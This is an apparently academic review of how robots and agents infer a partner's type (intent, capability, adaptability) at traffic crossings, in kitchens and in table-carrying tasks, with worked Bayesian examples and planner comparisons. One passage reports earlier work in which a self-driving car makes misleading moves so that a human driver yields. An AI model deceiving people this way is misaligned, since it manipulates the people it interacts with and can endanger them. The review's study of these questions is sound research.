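An equilibrium can have more than one explanation. At the crossing, even a completely selfish partner waits if they expect the robot to go, so a partner who yields may be generous or may just believe that the robot won't stop.

Most inverse games cannot separate these explanations because they assume that the drivers know each other's aims and only the observer has to infer them. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, drop that assumption. Their method infers each driver's aims and what each driver believes about the other's aims. In their example, one driver wants to move into another's lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other is aiming for. Both drive too cautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that they understand each other concludes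 that both want to stay in their lanes, and will predict their next moves badly.

For a simple class of games, Khan and colleagues prove that when drivers hold different views of each other, the standard method has some error that better fitting cannot remove. Even in those games, the search in their own method can stop at an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The method also cannot infer a belief that does not affect how a driver behaves. They tested it on simulated driving, so its accuracy with people is unknown.

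The distinction between a generous partner and a cautious one matters for safety. Both wait as long as the robot approaches the crossing assertively. But if the robot mistakes a cautious partner for a generous one and approaches slowly the next time, the partner may go. Harsanyi's definition of a type covers this case because it includes what a player believes about the others, but a type set made only of driving styles does not.

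### An inverse game with 819 real vehicles

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a game to recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Each driver in the game has ten parameters, including a preferred speed, a delay in noticing what others do, and a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts. With the parameters fitted to each driver, the equilibrium paths were on average 1 metre from the real ones.

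Prediction was much harder. When the model was given only the route and used average parameters from other drivers, its error was about 7.5 metres over roughly eight seconds. The researchers compared the game with two variants. In one, each driver ignores that others will react. In the other, all drivers minimise their total cost, as if everyone had a social value orientation of 45°. For vehicles with another vehicle nearby, the game's error was 0.47 metres smaller than the first variant's and 0.42 metres smaller than the second's.

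These drivers seem to anticipate each other while mostly looking after themselves. However, the gains are small compared with an error of 7.6 metres. The study also did not test angles between 0° and 45°, so it does not rule out drivers who are somewhat generous.

The recordings provided almost no information about the weight on avoiding conflicts, which is the parameter that would be most useful to a robot at a crossing. That weight only affects driving when two vehicles are about to come within roughly 3 metres of each other, and the typical predicted separation in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres, so changing it barely affected the model's fit. Khakpour and colleagues then simulated 93 tighter encounters, in which raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced collisions from 43% to 12%. Two drivers who look identical in ordinary traffic could therefore behave very differently in a near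 miss.

The researchers recommend choosing this weight to meet a safety target. That is sensible when building a traffic simulator, but a robot can't control how careful the driver in front of it is.

Their results on the perception delay give better support for inferring individual traits. A delay fitted to a particular driver made the model more accurate for that driver, but using a group's average delay raised the prediction error for new drivers from 7.42 to 7.66 metres. The robot would therefore need to estimate the delay during the encounter, and this method is too slow for that. It solves the game 56 times to fit one driver, and a typical interaction took 2.1 seconds to solve. At that rate the fit would take about two minutes, and the encounter would be over before it finished.

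### What a partner can do

Suppose a person doing housework with a robot always leaves the heavy box for the robot. The person may prefer other jobs or may be unable to lift the box. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, estimate capabilities because these carry over to new tasks. For example, someone who can't lift a heavy box probably can't lift a heavy suitcase either.

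They describe the partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as "can chop" or "can put things down in the bedroom". The household task has 20 of these, which makes about a million possible combinations. To calculate a likelihood, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every combination, so it samples instead:

1. After each task, draw 500 possible lists of capabilities at random.
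2. For each list, compute the plan that a team with those capabilities would follow.
3. Compare the plan with what the team actually did, and keep the list if the difference is below a threshold.
4. Set the belief in each capability to the share of all the kept lists, from this task and earlier ones, that include it. If the share is above one half, assume that the partner has the capability.

Pooling the kept lists averages the evidence from different tasks, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it. Averaging avoids the overconfidence that comes from counting evidence twice, but it can dilute one clear observation. Suppose that 80% of the random lists include a capability that the partner lacks. One task reveals this, and four others don't involve the capability. If the robot keeps the same number of lists from each task, its belief that the partner has the capability is 4 × 0.8/5 = 0.64, and it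 still assumes that the partner has it.

In the simulated household, the method identified nearly all of the partner's capabilities within five tasks. It did less well in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players fetch ingredients, chop them and deliver dishes. The partner had ten possible capabilities, and after five tasks the robot was still wrong about 18% to 20% of them. Kitchen work can be divided in many equally good ways, so knowing the partner's capabilities was not enough to predict its actions. The robot assigned the partner fewer jobs that the partner could not do, but two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct the robot's choices about as often as before.

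People's capabilities were even harder to infer. The researchers recorded 15 participants who each played 15 rounds of Overcooked with a computer assistant, giving 225 trajectories. The game blocked certain actions, so the researchers knew the participants' true capabilities. The table gives the share of capabilities that each version of the method got wrong.

| What the participant could not do | Compared with one plan | Compared with many plans |
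|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The original version failed because it assumed that each set of capabilities leads to a single best plan. A person who fetches the plate before the onion may have exactly the capabilities on a list and still not follow the plan computed from it, so the robot rejects the correct list. The original version usually kept fewer than 10 of the 500 lists per task, which left it little to learn from. The revised version computes up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them is close to what the person did. It kept between 120 and 175 lists over five tasks.

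The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor. Three of the ten capabilities concern vegetables, so a robot that assumed the first kind of partner could do everything would have an error of 0.30, almost the same as 0.29. For the third kind, its error would also be 0.30, compared with 0.27. The starting point was probably poor because a fully capable partner could do anything a restricted one does. The only sign of a missing capability is that the partner never uses it, and this sign is weaker when the robot allows for many different plans.

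Tisnikar and colleagues also assume that both sides know the goal and that the partner can overrule the robot when its plan won't work. A driver at a crossing doesn't cooperate in this way. A lorry driver who can't stop, for example, has no way to correct the robot's plan.

### Recognisers trained on past partners

A designer can also train a neural network to recognise partners. The usual design is an *encoder*, which compresses the history of an interaction into a short list of numbers. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reviews several encoders. In one, by Papoudakis and colleagues, a second network has to reconstruct the partner's behaviour from these numbers, which pushes the encoder to keep the information that distinguishes partners. Partners who behave alike end up with similar numbers,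 and the agent's policy takes the numbers as an input. The designer doesn't have to list the types or write down a likelihood, but it is hard to check what the numbers mean.

A language model can serve as a recogniser whose output people can read. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tests this in Overcooked with five types of partner: one with no special habits, three that favour pots, plates or serving, and one that mixes all three. The agent starts with a separate trained response for each type. It plays the first 20 of 400 steps with its response to the default partner. A program then turns statistics from those steps, such as how long the partner stood by the plates, into a short text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, compares the text with a rubric of typical values for each type and names the partner's type. The agent uses the matching response for the remaining 380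 steps.

The full system, ReCollab, also shows the language model five similar examples from recorded games. The table gives the share of partners it identified correctly, followed by the average score per game, in three kitchens.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the true type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| ReCollab | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
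| Language model with rubric only | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Bayesian update with handwritten likelihoods | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Agent never adapts | 46 | 190 | 44 |

Random guessing would identify 20% of the partners. The examples clearly help the language model. But logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did better in Cramped Room with the same kind of statistics. It also had a higher average score than ReCollab in two of the three kitchens. Most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of statistics, which the researchers made by measuring how informative each one was about the partner's type.

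Better recognition did not reliably bring a better score. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab identified more partners than logistic regression but scored 182 against 201, slightly less than an agent that never adapted. In Coordination Ring, raising accuracy from 58% to 96% added only 12 points to the score, while each method's scores varied by more than 35 points between runs. Some mistakes barely affect the score because the trained responses to two types are similar. Even at 96% accuracy, ReCollab scored 42 points less than the agent that knew the type from the start, although it needed only 5% of the game to identify its partner's type. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a pair that starts with a poor division of work can find it hard to change it.

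### New partners and flat learning curves

ReCollab was paired only with partner policies like the ones in its examples. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested *in-context* learners with new partners. These learners are sequence models that adapt by taking the history of the interaction as input, without further training. One kind learned from records of other agents improving with practice, and another learned to predict the action an expert would take. Both had succeeded in single-agent tasks, where their scores rise as the history gets longer.

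The training data covered about 150 million steps of a harder version of Overcooked, played with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed handwritten rules. If the models could infer a partner's habits from the history, their scores should have risen from one game to the next, but they stayed flat in almost every case. In familiar kitchens, the two methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, while the random agent averaged 8.0.

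The models sometimes did worse than random play. With the least independent partner in one of the kitchens, they scored −18 and −23, while random play scored 0. The game penalises delivering the wrong dish, so an agent that does nothing useful can outscore one that delivers wrong dishes.

Jing and colleagues checked several possible explanations. The models can't always see their partner, so the researchers gave them the partner's actions directly. In the same kitchen, the averages across all partners rose from −7.9 to −3.6 and from −15.9 to −11.8, still worse than random. Longer histories, larger models, a different kind of memory and training that directly maximised the score did not produce steady improvement during play either. The researchers conclude that the models fail to infer what the task requires about their partner, and seem to follow one average policy whoever they play with.

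That is a reasonable reading, though parts of the benchmark left little to learn. The most capable partner did most of the work itself. In four of the six familiar kitchens, random play with that partner earned 35 to 40 points, compared with 40 for the trained models. The main comparison was with random play, so it is also unclear how much a well-informed agent could have earned with the least capable partners. The models were small and trained only on this game, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. It is stronger evidence that training on many different partners does not by itself ensure that an agent learns to identify strangers.

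### The right type with the wrong response

An agent can identify its partner's type correctly and still act badly because it learned the wrong response to that type. Xing and colleagues call one cause of this *type confounding*. Type confounding is different from the problem of a recogniser that learns the quirks of its training partners and so misjudges new ones.

A type groups together partners who differ in other ways. During training, the agent may try one response mainly on the easy partners within a type and another mainly on the difficult ones. The first response then looks better, even if the second would have worked better with every single partner. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Xing and colleagues illustrate it with the recovery rates from a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones:

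| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery worked better for both sizes of stone. It looks worse overall because most patients who had it had large stones, which are harder to treat. An agent that treats "kidney stones" as one type and learns from the totals will choose closed surgery for everyone. At the crossing, a robot could make the same mistake about yielding drivers. If it practised going slowly mostly with drivers who brake early, and going at full speed mostly with drivers who barely slow down, going slowly would look safer whether or not it was.

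More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the imbalance stays the same. The remedy is to reweight the training data. Each result gets the weight

w = P(response | type) / P(response | type, individual)

so that a result counts for less if the agent used that response unusually often with that partner. Half of all the patients had open surgery, but 77% of those with large stones did, so each of their results gets a weight of 0.50/0.77 = 0.65. Each result from open surgery on a small stone gets a weight of 2.05. After reweighting, open surgery leads by 83% to 78%. The agent that Xing and colleagues trained with this correction estimated 84% and 79%, while a standard learning method estimated 77% and 83% and so preferred the wrong treatment.

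They also tested four existing methods for ad hoc teamwork, including encoders like the one described above, in a game where two predators must catch the same prey. One response was best with every partner. When the researchers changed how often each partner appeared in training, all four methods shifted towards whichever inferior response the new mix favoured. Increasing the time spent observing the partner from 5 steps to 15 raised the methods' rate of correct choices by only about 10% and left a gap of about 40% to the corrected method.

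The correction requires a record of which individual the agent was working with each time, and it assumes that nothing else influenced both the choice of response and the result. A simulator can provide that record, but traffic recordings rarely identify the same driver twice. A designer who trains on them would have to group drivers by a visible feature, such as vehicle type, and hope that drivers within each group differ little.

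## When the belief becomes correct, and partners who change or adapt

An agent that keeps applying Bayes' rule will eventually predict its partner well if the partner's type stays fixed and is in the type set. Game theorists first proved a version of this for players who repeatedly play the same game against each other. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) gave each player private beliefs about the others' strategies. They required only that these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are really using. If the players also respond optimally to their beliefs, they eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

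### What the convergence result guarantees

Albrecht and colleagues extended the part about prediction to stochastic Bayesian games, in which only one agent has to reason this way. The partner's type must stay fixed, the type set must contain it, and the prior must give every type in the set a probability above zero. Then, for any margin of error ε, there is a time after which

(1 − ε) × P_agent ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) × P_agent

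Here P_true is the real probability that play continues in a particular way, and P_agent is the probability the agent assigns to the same continuation. The result covers every continuation that has a real chance of happening.

The prior limits how wrong the agent's predictions can be in total, because the probability the agent gives to a whole history is at least the true type's prior times the history's probability under that type. In the earlier case, a robot gives "insisting" a prior of 1 in 100 and meets an insisting driver. Each time the robot confidently expects the driver to yield and the driver holds speed, the probability it gives to the history shrinks by a factor of about 3 relative to the probability under the true type. This gap can never exceed a factor of 100, and 3⁵ is 243, so the robot cannot be this wrong five times.

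However, the theorem does not limit how long this takes. A driver may clear the crossing before the fifth check, and one wrong prediction is enough to cause a clash. The result is much more reassuring for partners who work together all day than for two cars that meet once.

A partner who learns can still have a fixed type, because the program that defines a type can include learning. But the type set must then include the right learning program. This is difficult when both sides are learning, because each one's behaviour depends on what it believes about the other. Albrecht and colleagues cite work by Nachbar and by Foster and Young showing that in some games the players cannot all predict correctly while also acting optimally on their beliefs.

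### Predicting a partner without identifying it

An agent can predict its partner's actions accurately without knowing the partner's type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, both types of partner cooperate as long as the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defected, one type retaliates by defecting forever with probability 0.1, and the other does so with probability 0.5.

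If the agent always cooperates, both types always cooperate too. The agent predicts every move correctly, and its belief stays at one half for each type. If the agent defects once and the partner retaliates, the agent's belief in the second type rises to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and stays there, because both types would defect from then on. The agent again predicts every move correctly and never finds out which type its partner is.

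A robot that always waits at the crossing is in the same position. It correctly predicts that its partner will go, but it never learns whether the partner would have yielded. If the robot goes first one day, its record of correct predictions is no evidence of what the partner will do. The guarantee covers only the partner's behaviour along the path that the two actually follow.

### How much the prior matters

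Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior can affect long-term payoffs even though the belief corrects itself. Their experiment used 78 small games with two actions per player. Both players preferred the same outcome in 21 of the games and disagreed in the other 57. The agent considered ten types, always including the true one, and the researchers compared ten ways of computing the prior. The agent often learned the true type in three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20, but the effect of the prior persisted even in plays of 10,000 rounds.

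The effect of the prior persisted because the opening moves could settle the pair into a pattern that the agent could not find a way out of. An agent that plans far enough ahead can sometimes steer play back to a better pattern, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Planning only a little further could even increase the effect of the prior, because the agent then detected differences between types that it would have missed by planning fewer steps ahead, and so its opening moves depended more on the probability it assigned to each type.

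The agent consistently earned more when its prior favoured types with which it could earn a lot. A prior favouring types that would earn a lot themselves consistently raised the partner's earnings and made the results fairer. A prior favouring a random half of the types made no consistent difference, so the benefit did not come simply from having a more concentrated belief.

The researchers compare this to optimism. In their games, optimism risks little because each round is worth between 1 and 4 points and many more rounds follow. At the crossing, an optimistic prior would favour "yielding", and the robot could cause a clash before it had seen enough to correct itself.

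### Partners who switch type

Most type-based methods assume the partner's type never changes, according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022). When it does change, multiplying likelihoods can fail completely. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the partner's type is drawn at random each round. The first A reduces the likelihood of the B type to zero, and the first B does the same to the A type. Both products then stay at zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and leaves the agent with no belief.

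With noisy types the products never reach zero, but old evidence can still outweigh new evidence for a long time. Suppose a driver slows down at five checks, then decides to go first and holds speed at every check after that. The robot could update its belief in four ways:

- **Multiplying** the likelihoods, as before, treats the type as fixed.
- **Adding** the likelihoods gives what Albrecht and colleagues call the *sum posterior*.
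- **Forgetting** reduces the weight of old evidence. Here the robot takes the square root of the old odds before each update.
- **Modelling switches** allows for a change of type between checks, here with a probability of 5%. This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which a state that the robot cannot see changes at random over time.

The table starts from even odds and uses the same likelihoods as before.

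| Method | Odds of yielding after five slowdowns | Held speeds until "insisting" is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 16,807 to 1 | 9 |
| Adding | 7 to 1 | 6 |
| Forgetting | 43 to 1 | 2 |
| Modelling switches | 113 to 1 | 3 |

Adding solves the example with A and B. After 100 rounds with 50 of each action, both types have a total of 50, and the agent correctly believes that each occurs half the time. But adding can give the wrong answer when the type is fixed. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the type set contains this type and one that plays A or B at random. Each A adds 1 to the total for the true type and 0.5 to the total for the random type. The belief therefore settles at 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0, and more data cannot correct it. Multiplying would halve the odds of the random type every round.

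Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right proportions if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and never act at random. They argue that designers should avoid overlapping types anyway, and that programs often act less randomly as they learn. Neither point helps much with human drivers, who remain noisy. With the crossing's likelihoods, the robot's belief that a yielding driver is yielding would settle at 63%, however long it watched. With that belief, it would always wait unless a clash was less bad than a delay of about 11 seconds.

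The sum posterior can also miss correlations between partners' types. If two drivers always take opposite roles, one insisting and the other yielding, the sum posterior gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, although two of them never occur. Albrecht and colleagues fix this by keeping a belief over combinations of types. For five partners with ten types each, this requires 100,000 probabilities instead of 50.

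Forgetting helps the robot detect changes quickly, but it also makes the robot detect changes that haven't happened. A yielding driver holds speed at two checks in a row 9% of the time, which is enough to make the robot believe that the driver is insisting. That mistake wastes a few seconds. Mistaking an insisting driver for a yielding one is more dangerous. Insisting drivers slow down at one check in ten, and a single slowdown raises the belief in "yielding" to at least 70%, however long the driver has insisted. In the model with switches, the same slowdown after a long run of held speeds raises that belief to only 36%.

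Modelling switches therefore looks like the best of these methods, but the designer has to know how often partners switch. If the assumed rate is too low, the robot is again slow to correct itself, and if it is too high, the robot never becomes confident. Another approach is to detect the switch directly. The survey describes ConvCPD, which lays out the types' likelihoods over time like an image and uses a neural network to look for the moment of change. This helps when the partner has switched to a type whose probability has fallen to nearly zero, but the new type must still be in the type set.

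### A cook who changes the recipe

When a partner changes course, some of its earlier actions may still be relevant. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, studied this in a version of the earlier 30-recipe kitchen task in which the person may switch recipes partway through. A recipe is a goal, not a type, but the robot has the same problem with old evidence. Chopped vegetables could go into a salad or a stew, so a robot that forgets them after a switch loses a useful clue.

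The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. When a new action makes every subset incompatible with every recipe, the robot concludes that the person has switched recipes. It then searches for a set of old actions that could belong to the same recipe as the new one, first discarding actions that few recipes use. The robot also tends to do the jobs that many recipes share, which leaves the person with jobs that reveal more about which recipe they are following.

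The researchers tested all 870 pairs of a first and a second recipe with simulated people who switched recipes at most once. They compared their method with Jain and Argall's, which models switches with a hidden Markov model but relies on a short history. The new method identified the second recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, even when the simulated person made a mistake in 10% of actions. When the person kept to one recipe, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through.

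The older method only observes, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of detecting switches from the benefit of prompting the person to reveal the goal. Evidence from real people is also thin. In the one demonstration with a physical robot, a member of the research team switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, whereas the older method had trouble doing so until the last step. The new method took two to five seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable in a kitchen but far too slow at a crossing.

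### People who adapt to the robot

Some partners change because of what the agent does. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) treats the willingness to change as the partner's type. In the paper's task, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. It is better for the robot to face the door so its sensor can detect the way out, but the person does not know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way.

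The person's *adaptability*, α, is the probability of switching to the robot's way after a disagreement. The robot considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 for each, and the person refuses to switch. A person with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α, so the robot's probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The predicted chance that the person will switch next time falls from 50% to 25%, then to 17% after a second refusal. The full model also allows for occasional random actions. The robot starts by turning the table its own way, and switches to the person's way once it is confident that the person won't switch.

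The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table. They used only participants who initially preferred the worse direction. One group worked with the adaptive robot, a second with a robot that never gave in, and a third with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people changed to the better direction, compared with 26% after cross-training. Everyone changed with the robot that never gave in, because they could not finish otherwise, but they rated that robot as less trustworthy than the adaptive one.

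This is good evidence that a robot can lead some people to a better plan without forcing the others. It is weak evidence about safety, because the table in the video did not move when the person and the robot disagreed, and nobody could get hurt.

In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot assumed that people react only to the previous step, and this short memory could mislead it. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to let each other pass. When the person went back to their original direction, it happened to be the one the robot had just used, so the robot mistook stubbornness for willingness to adapt. The main experiment used three steps of history, which avoided the problem.

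Adaptability was fairly stable within the task. In another experiment, 43 people carried the table again after the robot's belief had returned to its starting point. Everyone who had adapted the first time did so again, but only 13% of those who had insisted changed their minds. The people who insisted trusted the robot more after it gave in, but most were no more willing to adapt.

### Partners who infer the robot's type

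In a further experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted with the table, 79% insisted again, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. Nikolaidis and colleagues could predict behaviour in the hallway from behaviour with the table in 62.5% of cases, which is not much better than chance.

People's comments suggest a reason. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Those who insisted had seen the robot give in, so they had inferred its type and were acting on that inference. Their measured adaptability was partly a result of the robot's behaviour. A person may become more stubborn after the robot gives in, and a model that treats adaptability as a fixed trait will not capture this cause.

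When both partners are learning about each other, their early actions are also harder to interpret. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander that a program and a simulated person steer together. The person knows only the horizontal position of the landing site and the program knows only the vertical one, so each has to infer the missing coordinate from the other's steering. If each assumes that the other already knows both coordinates, both end up with biased estimates, because they mistake the other's early guesses for signs of where it wants to land. If each allows for the other's learning, both find the right values. The simulated person followed the learning rule that the program expected.

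Drivers may also act to be understood. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a driver who chooses a path partly to show how badly they need to change lanes and partly to find out how the driver in the next lane will react. The model avoids Harsanyi's endless regress by limiting the depth of reasoning. The simplest driver assumes that the other car will keep a constant speed, the second responds to the first, and the third responds to the second. On recordings of real traffic, the model reduced the prediction error for necessary lane changes by up to 20% compared with a version without communication. Finding out about the other driver contributed more to this reduction than showing one's own intentions.

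A robot does not always benefit from showing its type, even to a partner who wants the same thing. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey considered a person and a robot arm building a tower together. The person does not know whether the robot can reach all the blocks or only the near ones. The robot could reveal this through its movements, but that would take time the pair could spend building. They computed the best behaviour and found that in short interactions, or with people who learn slowly, both types of robot should often act alike, so that the person cannot tell which type they have.

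They then had 30 people share control of a simulated car with a robot for three moves at a time. People scored higher overall with robots that hid their type, although the difference was not significant in parking, one of the three tasks. Three moves is very short, and in the researchers' simulations, revealing the robot's type was more often the better policy in longer interactions.

### Partners who gain by feigning a type

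Hiding a type can turn into deception when the two sides want different things. Sagheb and colleagues cite earlier work in which a self-driving car and a human driver both want to cross a junction first, and the car makes misleading moves to get the driver to yield. People can do the same to a robot, and Li and colleagues warn that human drivers may take advantage of cautious automated cars and bully them.

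A partner that would yield at the crossing has the same reason to bluff with its driving as to claim that it won't stop. It can hold its speed and brake late if the robot doesn't give way, and seeing it hold speed twice may be enough to make the robot wait. The partner loses almost nothing by bluffing as long as it can still stop.

A designer can account for this by changing the likelihoods. Suppose half of all yielding drivers bluff, behaving exactly like insisting ones until the last moment. Then seeing the driver hold speed, however many times, can at most double the odds of "insisting". If 99% of drivers yield, the robot's belief that this one is insisting stays below 2%. Without bluffing, five such observations were enough to make "insisting" the more likely type.

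A bluff delays the robot only slightly. The larger danger is that bluffing makes it harder to recognise drivers who really won't stop. A robot that learns to treat a driver's steady speed as weaker evidence that the driver won't stop will give way to bluffs less often, but it is also more likely to drive out in front of someone who means to keep going. The driver's most informative action comes at the last point where they can still brake, because a bluffing driver has to slow down there and an insistent one does not. The robot can use that evidence only if it can still stop too.

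## Choosing an action while the partner's type is uncertain

Whether the robot should go depends on its belief about the partner's type, how much harm a mistake would cause, and whether the robot can learn more before it has to commit. A 2% chance that the partner is insisting may be acceptable if a clash would scratch a bumper, but is far too high if it would break someone's leg.

### How sure the robot has to be

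Let p be the probability the robot assigns to its partner being insisting. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a yielding partner always lets the robot through in the end and an insisting one never does, whatever each did on the approach. The expected loss is then p × C seconds for going and 4 seconds for waiting, so the robot should go when p is less than 4/C.

If a clash wastes 20 seconds, the threshold is 0.2, and one slowdown is enough because it lowers p from 0.5 to 0.125. If a clash wastes 400 seconds, the threshold drops to 0.01. Two slowdowns lower p only to 0.02, so the robot needs a third.

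Now suppose that half of all partners insist, a clash costs 20 seconds, and the robot can check the partner's speed only once. The robot goes if the partner slows down, which happens at 40% of crossings. At 35% of crossings, the partner is yielding and the robot gets through. At the other 5%, an insisting partner slows for some other reason, and the two clash. The robot waits at the remaining 60%, so its average delay is 2.4 seconds. In the table, the total cost is the average delay plus the clash rate times C.

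| Rule | Average delay (s) | Clashes | Total cost if C = 20 | Total cost if C = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 4.0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Always go | 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 200.0 |
| Go after a slowdown at a single check | 2.4 | 5% | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Go only after slowdowns at three checks out of three | 3.3 | 0.05% | 3.3 | 3.5 |

When the penalty for a clash is 20 seconds, the one-check rule has a lower total of time and penalties than always waiting. But it clashes at one crossing in 20, and a robot that always waits never clashes. These clashes happen even though the robot's likelihoods are right, its type set is complete and it applies Bayes' rule correctly, because the designer's penalty makes saving 1.6 seconds per crossing worth one clash in every 20. Inference prevents nine in ten of the clashes that always going would cause, but it is still less safe than always waiting. A claim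 that inference makes a robot safer therefore means little until we know which rule it replaced.

A designer can easily misjudge how many seconds of delay a clash should count as. If the correct figure is 400 and the designer entered 20, the one-check rule results in a loss equivalent to 22.4 seconds per crossing, more than five times the loss from always waiting.

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) simulate a car that has to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre, among drivers of unknown style. They run each planner with five different penalties for unsafe events and draw a curve of its safety against its success. If one planner's curve is better at nearly every penalty, the designer can prefer that planner without first deciding how large the penalty for a near miss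 should be.

### Acting on a single type

The simplest way to use a belief is to pick the most likely type and plan as if it were certain. The robot then goes whenever p is below 0.5, no matter how much time a clash would waste. After one slowdown, it goes even if a clash would waste 400 seconds. Going then loses an average of 0.125 × 400 = 50 seconds, while waiting would take only 4. This shortcut suits tasks in which a wrong guess does little harm, such as Liu and colleagues' on-screen task, where the robot plans around the job that the person is most likely heading for.

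When the type is a number on a scale, the robot can instead plan for the average value under its belief, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*. This works well if the belief is concentrated around one value. But suppose that drivers with an aggressiveness below 0.6 yield, and the robot gives even odds to 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, a value the robot believes is impossible, so it plans for a driver who yields and clashes half the time.

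Sunberg and Kochenderfer also include two planners that don't estimate anyone's type. One treats every driver as normal, which makes the car overconfident. The other treats each driver's style as randomly redrawn at every step, so a driver who has just made room is considered as likely as any other to block the car a moment later. Under this assumption, watching a driver reveals nothing about their later style, and the car is overcautious. In the crossing example, the same assumption would keep p at 0.5, and the robot would always wait.

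All of these planners need little computation because, for each decision, the robot solves one planning problem in which it has nothing left to learn about the other drivers.

### Averaging the value of each action

A better method keeps the whole belief and averages the results of each action over the types. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed a widely used version in 1995, called *QMDP*. The Q stands for the value of an action, and MDP for *Markov decision process*, a model in which actions move the world from state to state and the agent can always see the state. QMDP has three steps:

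1. For each type, compute the cost of each action as if the robot knew the type.
2. Average these costs, weighting each type by its probability.
3. Take the action with the lowest average.

For a simple choice between going and waiting, this gives p × C against 4, so the robot uses the correct threshold.

The method fails when the robot could give up some time to learn the partner's type. Step 1 treats the type as known for the rest of the encounter, so the robot plans as if it will know the type after its next action, whichever action it takes. Suppose a clash causes a 20-second delay and the partner is still a hundred metres away, where both types hold their speed. Besides going and waiting, the robot can hang back for a moment, which loses 0.5 seconds and reveals nothing. It can also edge forward, which loses 1 second and makes every yielding partner brake but no insisting partner.

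A robot that knew the type would lose no time with a yielding partner and 4 seconds with an insisting one, or 2 seconds on average. QMDP adds these 2 seconds to the time lost to either delay.

| Action | Cost according to QMDP | True cost with the best follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 |
| Hang back | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| Edge forward | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

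The robot waits because it expects waiting to cause less delay. Its belief doesn't change, so it makes the same choice at each step and loses another half second. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that planners based on QMDP or the average type place no value on learning a driver's type, so they will not give up immediate reward to learn it, even when that is the best thing to do. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's lane-change task, the car seldom has to give up reward for information, so this flaw matters only in some of their tests.

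For a short list of types, QMDP requires solving one ordinary planning problem per type and taking a weighted sum of the results. With 30 types, a designer can often solve all 30 problems in advance.

### Planning over future beliefs

To judge whether edging forward is worthwhile, the robot has to work out what it will believe after each possible response. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes this problem. The state includes things the agent cannot see, here the partner's type. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, and a solution specifies the best action for every belief it might hold. An action can then be good because of where it moves the robot, because of what the robot will learn from it, or both.

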